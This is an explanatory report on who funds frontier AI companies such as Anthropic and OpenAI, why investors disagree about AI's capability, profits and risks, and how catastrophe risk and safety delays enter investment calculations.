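# What investors in frontier AI companies expect, why they disagree, and how their expectations shape funding and governance

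## Who funds frontier AI companies and what they are betting on

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do little else. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI in 2026, develop such models inside larger businesses. All of them must pay for enormous amounts of computing power before they know what the next model will earn. Most of the money comes from investors or from the profits of an older business. The people who supply this money disagree about how capable AI will become, who will profit from it and whether anyone can keep it under control. Their expectations matter to others because they can attach conditions to their money or stop supplying it.

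### The sums raised and spent

The figures vary in reliability. A company that offers shares to the US public must file a prospectus, known as an S-1, that discloses its finances, governance and risks. Auditors check its full-year accounts but usually not its part-year figures. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and amended it in November. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that, according to the amended version, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding in 2021 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its shares began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal reports that the offering totalled $81.3 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and that technology companies privately bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

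The figures for OpenAI, which has put off its own listing, come from press reports. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg story with unnamed sources, reports a $122 billion round in March at a valuation of $852 billion and the first $11 billion of a new round. Days later, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, relaying CNBC, put the new round at $15 billion, half of what OpenAI had first hoped for. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) also lists $110 billion raised in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Since $730 billion plus $122 billion equals $852 billion, February and March look like two stages of one round, so adding them together would probably count the same money twice.

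SpaceX is a listed company and reports every quarter. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, including $16.4 billion for AI, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. KSL reports that the company expects spending to stay near that level. This conflicts with The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion*, according to which its finance chief forecast $35–40 billion for the fourth quarter.

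Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft spend far more than any of these. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on the Turkish finance site Hisse.net, reports that the four companies spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, nearly equal to the $498 billion of cash from their operations. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a figure of over $515 billion for the same months, apparently because it includes finance leases. It also adds up the companies' own spending forecasts for the full year, which total $720–740 billion.

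| Who | Sum | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $122 billion raised in March 2026; about $15 billion more by mid-November | Press reports (Hindustan Times, Interfax-Ukraine) |
| Anthropic | $141.1 billion raised from 2021 to September 2026 | Company filing (CNN Chile) |
| Anthropic | $107.3 billion in shares sold in November 2026 | Press report (The Tech Portal) |
| SpaceX's AI business | $16.4 billion of capital spending, July to September 2026 | Company's quarterly results (KSL) |
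| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 | Company guidance, added up by Fitzgerald |

The rows can't be added into a total, because some record money coming in and others money going out, and a dollar that Amazon invests in Anthropic may return to Amazon as payment for computing. Not all of the four companies' spending is for AI, but they spend more in one quarter than Anthropic raised privately in five years, so many of the largest bets on AI are decisions by executives about their own companies' cash. That cash is running short, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

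### Whose money it is

Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* describes Anthropic's early backers as mostly individuals, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. They backed the company's research on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, led the first round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Such people invest their own money, so they have no deadline for returning it, and philanthropists who make grants don't expect the money back at all. But both can be patient only while they are solvent. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million round in 2022. FTX collapsed that year, and the Anthropic shares were sold through the bankruptcy proceedings.

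A venture fund, by contrast, lasts about ten years, often with an extension of a year or two. Its money comes from pension funds, university endowments, foundations and rich families. The managing partners spend the early years buying stakes in young companies and the later years turning those stakes into cash by selling the companies or listing them on a stock exchange. They commonly charge around 2% a year and keep a fifth of the profit. They also want a reputation for finding winners early, since that helps them raise the next fund.

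Most of a venture fund's investments disappoint, and a few make up for the rest. A fund might put $5 million into each of twenty companies. If ten return nothing, six return what the fund paid ($30 million in total) and three return triple ($45 million in total), the fund recovers $75 million of the $95 million it put into those nineteen. If the twentieth returns fifty times the investment ($250 million), the fund more than triples its investors' money before fees. It would have lost money without that company, but another failure among the other nineteen would have made little difference. A venture partner can therefore sensibly invest in a company she expects to fail, provided that success would be large enough. Her investment is evidence that she saw some chance of an enormous return, but only weak evidence that she thought it likely.

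In 2023, Spark Capital became the first venture firm to lead an Anthropic funding round. One of its partners, Yasmin Razavi, had pushed for the investment while several other firms were more interested in OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, drawing on media reports, puts Spark's total investment at $777 million and the stake's value at $7 billion. Iconiq, which manages the fortunes of Mark Zuckerberg and others, led a later round in late 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. It has said the investment would be a success only if Anthropic joined the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty leading US companies.

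The fund's closing date also affects which forecasts matter to it. A fund that opened in 2023 has to pay out in the early or middle 2030s, so an AI industry that first turns a good profit in 2045 is of little use to it. Even a listing does not bring cash at once. Anthropic's rules bar most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, and holders of more than 0.5% for up to a year, with some exceptions.

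Firms that manage ordinary people's savings now invest in frontier AI companies alongside venture firms. T. Rowe Price, which took part in OpenAI's November round, runs mutual funds whose savers can withdraw their money on any working day. US rules let such a fund hold at most 15% in assets it cannot sell quickly, which usually include shares in unlisted companies.

A strategic investor is a company that invests in an AI developer partly to gain a customer, a supplier or access to its models. It invests its own money, which ultimately belongs to its shareholders, and has no deadline for returning it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a Reuters summary of the prospectus. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud computing. Google has committed up to $40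 billion to Anthropic and can expect Anthropic to make about $114.5 billion in purchases.

Amazon's position therefore differs from Spark's. If competition wipes out model developers' profits, Amazon may still earn well from renting them computers. But if Anthropic fails altogether, Amazon's shares in it and Anthropic's promised purchases would both lose their value. Amazon also committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February, alongside $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. With money in both rivals, Amazon is evidently betting that somebody will need a great deal of computing, but its holdings give little indication of which developer it expects to win.

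Sovereign funds invest a state's wealth. GIC and Temasek of Singapore and MGX of the United Arab Emirates all hold stakes in Anthropic, and a group of Emirati backers joined OpenAI's latest round. These funds generally have no outside clients to repay on a fixed date, though a government short of cash can draw on them. Governments often want more than a financial return, such as data centres at home, supplies of advanced chips, or an economy less dependent on oil. Sovereign and strategic investors can be hard to tell apart. For example, Humain, which put $3 billion into xAI in February, is an AI company backed by the Saudi state.

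Public shareholders can sell on any trading day. Some choose the shares themselves, but many others hold them through index funds, which buy whatever an index contains, and so need not have any view about AI. Anthropic could enter the Nasdaq-100 after fifteen trading days. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would in effect buy the whole group of large AI companies. Investors who choose the shares themselves can change their minds quickly. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers put the company's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.1–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Anthropic ended its first day of trading at about $1.8 trillion, counting all the shares that employees and others may still receive.

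### What a share entitles its holder to

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits (economic rights) and a say in decisions such as the election of directors (voting rights). A company can separate the two by issuing different classes of share. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon will own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.

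The separation limits how much investors can influence a company. A shareholder who thinks the company takes too many risks, or too few, can use her votes to push for change if she has enough of them. Without votes, she can sell her shares, argue in private or refuse to invest in the next round. Refusing puts more pressure on the company when it is short of money than when it has $132 billion in hand.

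The company's legal form matters too. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, they must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation in 2025.

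Such a company can pay dividends like any other, and Delaware law does not fix how much weight directors must give each interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. So the form protects directors who give up some profit for the stated benefit more than it compels directors to do so. Axios suggested that the duty to balance these interests could lead some investors to value Anthropic's shares lower. The shares still sold at $83, above the advertised range of $70–78, but nobody can know whether they would have sold for more without the duty.

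### Three questions on which expectations differ

Investors can disagree about how capable AI will become and when, which companies will keep the profits, and whether the systems will stay aligned and under control.

Expectations about capability range from a useful kind of software to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, finds that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s for AI that roughly matches people across most work. A large survey of experts gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at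 every task. Investors may not share these forecasters' and researchers' views, but for a fund with a ten-year term, the choice of whether to invest can depend on which of these dates it expects.

Even if AI becomes very capable, the profits could go to the developers, to the firms that sell them chips and computing, or to customers who get more work done for less. In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran (2026) reports that Gavin Ezekowitz, chief investment officer of BFA Global Investors, expects Anthropic to take a large share and says many investors agree, though he is one fund manager speaking on the day of the listing. *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that others doubt Anthropic can keep growing so fast while rivals offer cheaper open-source tools. Much of Anthropic's revenue already goes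 to suppliers. Its accounts show computing and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion from January to September, on revenue of $33.2 billion. SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting computing capacity to developers, including Anthropic, and much less from its own models.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Control here means people's ability to monitor, correct and stop the system, though in company law it means voting power. A failure could be a recoverable accident, such as a breach, a lawsuit or a ban, which costs a company money while markets keep working. It could also be a catastrophe, such as human extinction, in which no financial asset pays its holder anything. Anthropic's prospectus links catastrophe to ordinary business losses. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*,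 count 94 pages of risk factors out of 335, including a warning that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which might expose the company to product liability and harm its reputation. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic's shareholders think such an outcome is.

An investor can be optimistic about one of these questions and pessimistic about another. Suppose Ruth runs a venture fund and Omar picks shares for a pension scheme. Ruth expects AI to do most office work by 2031 and trusts engineers to keep it under control. But she thinks competition will push the price of using a model down to the cost of running it, so she buys small firms that will gain from cheap AI and doesn't invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Omar expects progress to slow, offices in 2040 to look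 much like today's, and a serious breach or two along the way. But he believes businesses seldom change a supplier once they have built their work around it, so he buys Anthropic at a price that allows for some lawsuits. Someone who saw only their holdings would wrongly conclude that Omar expects AI to change more than Ruth does.

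## Why investors who see the same evidence expect different outcomes

Ruth and Omar could both read Anthropic's prospectus and still disagree as much as before. Sarma and colleagues report that professional forecasters with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AI will become generally capable and how dangerous it will be. Better information would narrow some of these differences, but it would do much less to narrow those that come from what people already believed or what they have already bought.

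### Prior beliefs and historical analogies

A prior belief is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence. Suppose Ruth gives a 50% chance to the claim that AI will break with economic history, and Omar gives it 5%. Then a new model does something that both agree is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. They should each multiply their odds by three. Ruth's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75%, and Omar's go from 1:19 to 3:19, which is about 14%. Neither is mistaken and both have moved in the same direction, yet the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 61. Two more results of the same strength would bring Ruth to 96% and Omar to 59%. In time they would converge, provided they kept agreeing about what each result meant.

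Investors also disagree about how to interpret early data on AI's adoption and economic effects. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and an investor who expects AI to break with history takes this as a sign that it faces few barriers to adoption. Sarma and colleagues also cite research on the Danish labour market that found hardly any economic effect through early 2024. This seems to count against her view, but she can reply that electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. Sceptics and believers in a great invention would both predict slow early returns, so seeing them gives neither group a reason to change its mind.

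People who lack decisive figures tend to argue from precedent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or earlier computers. They argue that even if AI becomes very capable, firms will need years to reorganise their work around it, and regulation will slow adoption further. Others reply that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might fit itself into a firm's routines and remove the obstacles to its own use. In that case, older inventions would be a poor guide.

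Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is fundamentally a philosophical one about history. Their most instructive example is the disagreement between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s, and Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's best-known book. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the data, while Modis sees the steep middle of an S-curve, which will flatten. Kurzweil has replied that they differ only about how long the flattening will take. An exponential and the first half of an S-curve look almost identical, so the data they share can't show who is right. Where an S-curve will flatten is also hard to predict. Using figures from the early 2000s, Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, though he offered this more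 as an illustration than a forecast. In the United States, it is now about 92%.

But Fisher and Severini probably go too far in setting technical evidence aside. Researchers can test whether larger models handle kinds of problems they weren't trained on, and Sarma and colleagues say that whether larger models will be enough to reach AGI is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasts.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tried to find the exact points where optimists and pessimists about AI diverge. The study used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026 into separate premises, then compared the two sides' reasoning. On existential risk, claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the points on which disagreement rested, while forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of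 those points. On jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the points of disagreement. The optimists mostly argued that machines have long taken over routine tasks and new work has followed. Some pessimists replied that AI can take over thinking itself, so the old pattern will not repeat. Podcast guests are not a sample of investors, and human coders checked the output for only thirty speakers. But anyone who values an AI company has to predict how AI will affect jobs, because a firm will pay more for software that replaces a salary than for software that saves an hour a day.

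### Unequal information

Some investors know more than others. A firm that leads a funding round can usually ask for accounts and plans that outsiders never see. Amazon and Google also see part of Anthropic's demand for computing because they supply it. Employees try models long before customers do. OpenAI, for example, spent six months on safety work and adjustments before it released GPT-4.

The gap between investors with and without inside access may widen. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use and a fifth expected public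 release. The most common reasons given for keeping them internal were that a release would help competitors and that computing power is scarce. If companies do keep these models internal, investors without inside access will have to value the companies without having seen their best models.

Published test results are only a partial remedy. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems on which developers compare their models. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results of a new model, o3. People with first-hand experience can also be wrong. In a trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but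 believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but an insider's enthusiasm is still weaker evidence than a measurement.

*Why Don't We Agree?*, a study of a social network of investors, gives a rough idea of how much investors would still disagree if they all had the same information. About half of the disagreement on the network is between people who follow different investment approaches, such as studying company accounts or studying price charts. The paper attributes this half mainly to different models of what makes a share valuable, and attributes disagreement among people with the same approach mainly to different information. The proportion could be quite different among the funds that buy stakes in OpenAI, because they may not resemble the users of a social network.

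Investors could also learn from one another, since a well-informed person's purchase is evidence. If they all did, their opinions would become more alike. Gwynne's *When Investors Disagree* describes research by Snehal Banerjee and Ilan Kremer on the alternative, that traders "agree to disagree". Each knows what the others think but believes they have misread the evidence. That assumption fits some trading volume data better than the assumption that traders learn from one another.

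### Fund horizons, holdings and self-selection

A fund's closing date may influence what its managers believe as well as which forecasts they use. A partner who has to pay out her investors by 2034 doesn't have to choose between Kurzweil and Modis, because exponential growth and an S-curve that bends in 2040 would look much the same over that decade. But she also had to raise the fund, and pension funds were unlikely to commit money to a plan whose profits would arrive after it closed. The people who run AI venture funds are therefore likely to be people who expected profits sooner. This is an inference from how funds work, and a short horizon doesn't make everyone an optimist. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's effects, as Fisher and Severini note, and his estimates were small.

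Owning a stake gives investors reasons to think well of it. A venture partner has told her own investors why she bought, and she will point to her unsold holdings when she asks them for more money. A partner who turned Anthropic down in 2023 would find it awkward to change his mind, which gives him a reason to call today's valuation a bubble. People on all sides accuse others of having such motives. Fisher and Severini quote the venture investor Marc Andreessen, who has claimed that some chief executives warn about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen has an interest in the matter too, because his firm makes its money from start-ups that regulation might burden.

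Yet investors would be more optimistic than other people even if ownership had no effect on their judgement, because optimists are more likely to buy. Participants in a study by Field and colleagues described similar self-selection among researchers, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities for AI companies. Self-selection also affects the forecasts that investors read. Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) relied on surveys of experts, and Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. But many of Anthropic's first backers invested because they worried about AI's dangers, so not all investors are optimists about profits.

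To separate self-selection from the effect of ownership, a researcher would need to know what the same people thought before and after they bought. If their optimism rose only after the purchase, ownership would be the more likely cause.

### How optimists set the price

Self-selection also affects what a company appears to be worth. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that a share's price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority of potential investors, as long as that minority can buy the entire supply (as restated in Bart and Masse 1981).

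Suppose a private company has two stakes to sell, and five investors can each buy one. They value a stake at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, an average of 100. The highest price at which both stakes sell is 120, which is 20% above the average valuation. If the investors come to disagree more, and value a stake at 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180, the average is still 100, but the price rises to 140 because two investors will now pay at least that much.

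The result depends on how many stakes need buyers:

| Stakes that need buyers | Price when values run from 60 to 140 | Price when values run from 20 to 180 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 120 | 140 |
| Three | 100 | 100 |
| Four | 80 | 60 |

In a listed company, pessimists can add to the supply of shares by selling short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If just the gloomiest of the five could do this, there would be three stakes to sell, and the price would be 100 in both cases. In an unlisted company there is usually no share to borrow, so pessimists can only decline to buy. They weren't going to buy anyway, so this has no effect on the price. They could sell short a listed company that depends on the developer, such as a chip supplier, but that company may prosper for other reasons.

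With four stakes to sell, wider disagreement lowers the price because the company has to sell to someone who has grown more doubtful. Miller's effect therefore depends on optimists having enough money, and frontier AI companies now need a lot of it. OpenAI's autumn round at $1.25 trillion raised about half of what the company had first hoped for. Investors who were enthusiastic at that price may have been running short of cash, or the company may have shrunk the round for its own reasons. Real rounds also differ from the example because the company and a lead investor negotiate the price, and they may set it below what others would have paid.

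The two buyers value the stake at 130 on average in the first case and 160 in the second, so someone who asked only them might conclude that investors in general were enthusiastic. The example also suggests how alarming news could raise a valuation. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer system, some investors will take it as proof that the model is powerful, and others will expect lawsuits. When the optimists' estimates rise as much as the pessimists' fall, the price goes up.

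Researchers have tested Miller's argument on listed shares, with mixed results. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* finds clear overvaluation among shares that are hard to sell short and on which opinions differ, but no systematic overvaluation where only one of these conditions holds. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* finds that shares on which analysts disagreed more earned higher returns, whereas Miller's argument implies that they should have been overpriced and earned lower ones. *Belief Dispersion in the Stock Market* offers a model that allows for both results. In it, wider disagreement goes with lower returns when investors are relatively optimistic about a share, and with higher returns otherwise. Miller's argument would seem to fit an unlisted AI company well, since opinions differ widely and short selling is nearly impossible. But its shares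 seldom change hands, so any overvaluation would be hard to detect.

Hong and Sraer (2016), in *Speculative Betas*, argue that when investors disagree about the stock market's prospects, they disagree most about the shares most sensitive to the market, and limits on short selling leave those shares overpriced. By the same reasoning, disagreement about AI should inflate the price of OpenAI more than the price of Alphabet, which also earns money from advertising.

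Anthropic's listing offers a partial test of Miller's argument. Since November, pessimists have in principle been able to sell its shares short, but few shares may be available to borrow while most earlier holders are barred from selling. If Miller is right, the price should tend to fall as those restrictions end. But the extra shares for sale could push the price down even if he is wrong.

### Buying in order to sell to a greater optimist

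Miller's optimists believe a share is worth what they pay for it. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, show that buyers can pay more than they think a share is worth to keep, because they can resell it. They call behaviour speculative if the right to resell a share makes investors willing to pay more than they would if they had to keep it for ever. In their example, a share pays either $1 or nothing each year, and everyone values $1 next year at 75 cents today. Two groups of investors, here called A and B, disagree about how the chance of a dividend depends on the previous year's dividend.

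| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a dividend next year, after a year without one | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a dividend next year, after a year with one | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Worth of the share if held for ever, after a year without a dividend | $1.33 | $1.45 |
| Worth of the share if held for ever, after a year with a dividend | $1.22 | $1.91 |

Group B values the dividends more highly than Group A does, at $1.45 after a year without a dividend and $1.91 after a year with one. But after a year without a dividend, members of Group A can buy the share, wait until the company pays a dividend, and sell to Group B for $1.91. That plan is worth $1.75 to them, more than holding the share forever, so they outbid Group B. Members of Group B then realize that they can sell to Group A after a year without a dividend, which makes the share worth $2.03 to them after a year with one. This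 raises what Group A will pay, which again raises what Group B will pay, until the price settles at about $1.85 after a year without a dividend and $2.08 after a year with one. Both prices exceed anyone's estimate of what the dividends are worth.

After a bad year, the owners pay $1.85 for dividends that they value at $1.33. Venture capital resembles the model because a fund has to sell eventually, and each new round or listing may bring a buyer willing to pay more. A partner who thinks OpenAI is worth $900 billion might reasonably buy at $1.25 trillion if she expects enthusiastic stock-market investors to pay $1.5 trillion. Her purchase would then reflect her view of other investors as much as her view of AI.

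Harrison and Kreps's model assumes that investors are indifferent to risk, have unlimited money and know what the price will be in every eventuality. They call the last of these a "heroic assumption". Prospective investors in Anthropic cut their estimates of its value sharply before the listing, so anyone who had bought expecting to resell to someone more optimistic could easily have lost money.

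### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Harrison and Kreps also assume that investors have no influence on the business, so their opinions change the share price but not the dividends. Sociologists who study expectations drop that assumption. In *Imagined Futures* (2016), Jens Beckert starts from the premise that investors in something new cannot calculate the odds, so they act as if a particular picture of the future will come true. He calls such pictures "fictional expectations", meaning that nobody can check them at the time of the decision, not that they are false.

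Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how promises about new technologies attract money, staff and political support. Once enough people have joined in, the promise becomes a target they feel obliged to meet. Moore's law is an example. Gordon Moore observed a steady rate of improvement in computer chips, and the industry began to plan by that rate. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies all knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up that rate.

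On this account, AI developers forecast very capable systems within a few years, and investors who believe them, or who expect others to, pay for more computing. Models trained with more computing perform better, fairly predictably, which makes the next forecast easier to believe. Fisher and Severini even say that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

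Sarma and colleagues find this circularity in the behaviour of the large technology companies. The biggest investors among them often make the boldest forecasts, so outsiders cannot treat the spending as independent confirmation. Executives may even spend without believing the forecasts, because they fear a competitor will reach AGI first, and a handful of very rich companies may have few better uses for their cash. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless place capital investment among their most robust signals of progress towards AGI. Their scale is supposed to rate each signal's consistency and independence, and a high mark for independence is hard to reconcile with the circularity they describe.

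The more sceptical researchers told Field and colleagues that AI companies have an incentive to over-promise because they answer to investors, whereas academics answer to reviewers. A start-up founder said that these companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and so have to manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue. These are opinions about other people's motives, and the interviews did not measure whether anyone had inflated a forecast. A former employee of an AI company instead attributed insiders' confidence to having seen, year after year, earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false.

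A simpler explanation for the investment is that investors respond to results. Anthropic already has tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and its customers are presumably paying for work its models already do. METR found that the length of task AI agents can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An investor could buy on those grounds without ever having read a forecast. This explanation works better for 2026 than for the early years, because Anthropic's first backers invested before it had anything to sell and so must have acted on expectations.

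The results still depend partly on earlier investment, because investors paid for the computing that produced the better models. Part of the industry's revenue comes from investors too, since Anthropic can pay SpaceX for computers with money it has raised from shareholders. Revenue is also unlikely to explain why estimates of Anthropic's value fell and then largely recovered within two months.

The sociologists' account is also limited, because belief and money cannot make a technology do what it is unable to do. In the 1980s, expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, set off a boom in start-ups and government programmes. The most ambitious project, Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade, but the boom still collapsed. Today's spending is several hundred times larger, but it already absorbs nearly all the operating cash of the four biggest spenders.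 To spend much more, they will need lenders and new shareholders, who can ask to see the revenue first.

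## How the chance of catastrophe enters an investment decision

An investor who thinks AI has a 30% chance of destroying humanity may buy the same shares as one who puts the chance at 1%, because a catastrophe would ruin them both whatever they had bought. An investor who cares only about money will therefore choose the asset that does best if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

### Why a purely financial investor may ignore catastrophe

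Suppose an investor can buy either a stake in an AI company or a fund that holds no AI companies. Without a catastrophe, the stake returns 2.0 times the money on average and the fund returns 1.5 times. A catastrophe with probability q wipes out both, so the expected returns are 2.0 × (1 − q) for the stake and 1.5 × (1 − q) for the fund. These are 1.98 and 1.49 at q = 1%, and 1.40 and 1.05 at q = 30%. The stake's expected return is a third higher than the fund's in both cases, because q reduces the two figures in the same proportion.

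Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, compared Anthropic's bonds with its shares and thought the shares were a much better buy. The possibility of the company killing everyone didn't change his ranking, since in that case "the stock and the bond perform identically". An investor who expects extinction can't profit by shorting the company either, because nobody would be left to pay them.

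Extinction is therefore an awkward subject for a prospectus, which is meant to help buyers judge what a share is worth. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered satirical risk factors for the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. In one of them, the writer advises investors to estimate the "terminal value" of the company's assets, then reconsiders the word "terminal". Analysts use the term for what a business will be worth beyond the years they forecast in detail, which makes up much of the value of a fast-growing company.

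The joke points to a weakness in the example, which assumes that both assets pay out on the same date. If catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, a payment due in two years has a 96% chance of arriving, and one due in twenty years has a 67% chance. A pessimist should therefore prefer assets that pay out soon, and may prefer to spend her money now. If enough people did so, interest rates would rise.

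The example also assumes that the stake's return is unrelated to the danger. But in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) observes that the futures in which AI makes people richest are also those in which it seems most likely to kill them. Suppose AI is equally likely to stall, so that the stake returns 1.0, or to succeed, so that it returns 3.0. The average is still 2.0. But if catastrophe can only follow success, it removes the stake's best outcomes. When 60% of successes end in catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is 30%, and the stake's expected return is 1.10, against 1.05 for the fund. If the overall chance exceeds one in three, the fund has the higher expected return. A purely financial investor can therefore ignore a moderate danger, but perhaps not a large one that comes from the success she is betting on.

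### Who gains from a safety delay

An investor would like q to be lower even when it doesn't affect what she buys. Suppose the AI company could delay a new model for further safety work, and the delay would cost it 5% of its value and cut q from 10% to 9%. An investor who holds only this company expects 2.0 × 0.90 = 1.80 without the delay and 1.9 × 0.91 = 1.73 with it, so she rejects it. The delay raises her chance of being paid from 90% to 91%, a relative increase of about 1.1%, so she would accept it only if it cost the company less than about 1.1% of its value.

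A pension scheme with 5% of its portfolio in the company would lose 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of the portfolio, from the delay, while the lower chance of catastrophe benefits everything it owns. For every $100 the portfolio would be worth with neither a catastrophe nor a delay, the scheme expects $90.00 without the delay and $99.75 × 0.91 = $90.77 with it, so it should accept the delay. So should any investor with less than about 22% of their wealth in the company. Founders and early employees often have far more than that, so on purely financial grounds the people closest to a company's decisions may be the least willing to delay.

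*Who Can Say No?* (2026), which argues for stronger control over frontier AI, appeals to large diversified owners such as asset managers, pension funds and sovereign funds. These owners have trillions of dollars exposed to frontier AI and cannot hedge a loss that hits the whole portfolio. The paper bases its appeal on their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they manage. A trustee who failed to price a publicly known risk could not later plead ignorance. But pricing the risk would do little good if the risk were extinction, since all long-lived assets would lose value together. The trustee would have to press companies to be safer, and many owners lack the votes to do that.

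The pension scheme's calculation assumes that a sure gain is as good as a gamble with the same average, and that the delay does not harm the scheme's other holdings. The cost is higher than 0.25% if those holdings include chip makers that supply the company, and probably lower if they include the company's rivals, which will pick up some of the lost customers.

The most doubtful assumption is that one company's delay can lower q by a whole percentage point. If rivals carry on, q may fall only from 10% to 9.9%. The scheme's expected payoff would then be $89.87 with the delay and $90.00 without it, so it should reject the delay too. The delay is worth its cost only if it lowers q by at least 0.23 percentage points.

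Investors also value their own survival. In the example, an investor who put $1 million into the company and owns nothing else gives up about $71,000 of expected return by agreeing to the delay. US regulators generally value a statistical life at about $10 million, from which Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, infers that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a person. At that rate, the investor should accept the delay. A founder with billions at stake gives up much more, though rich people also tend to pay more for safety.

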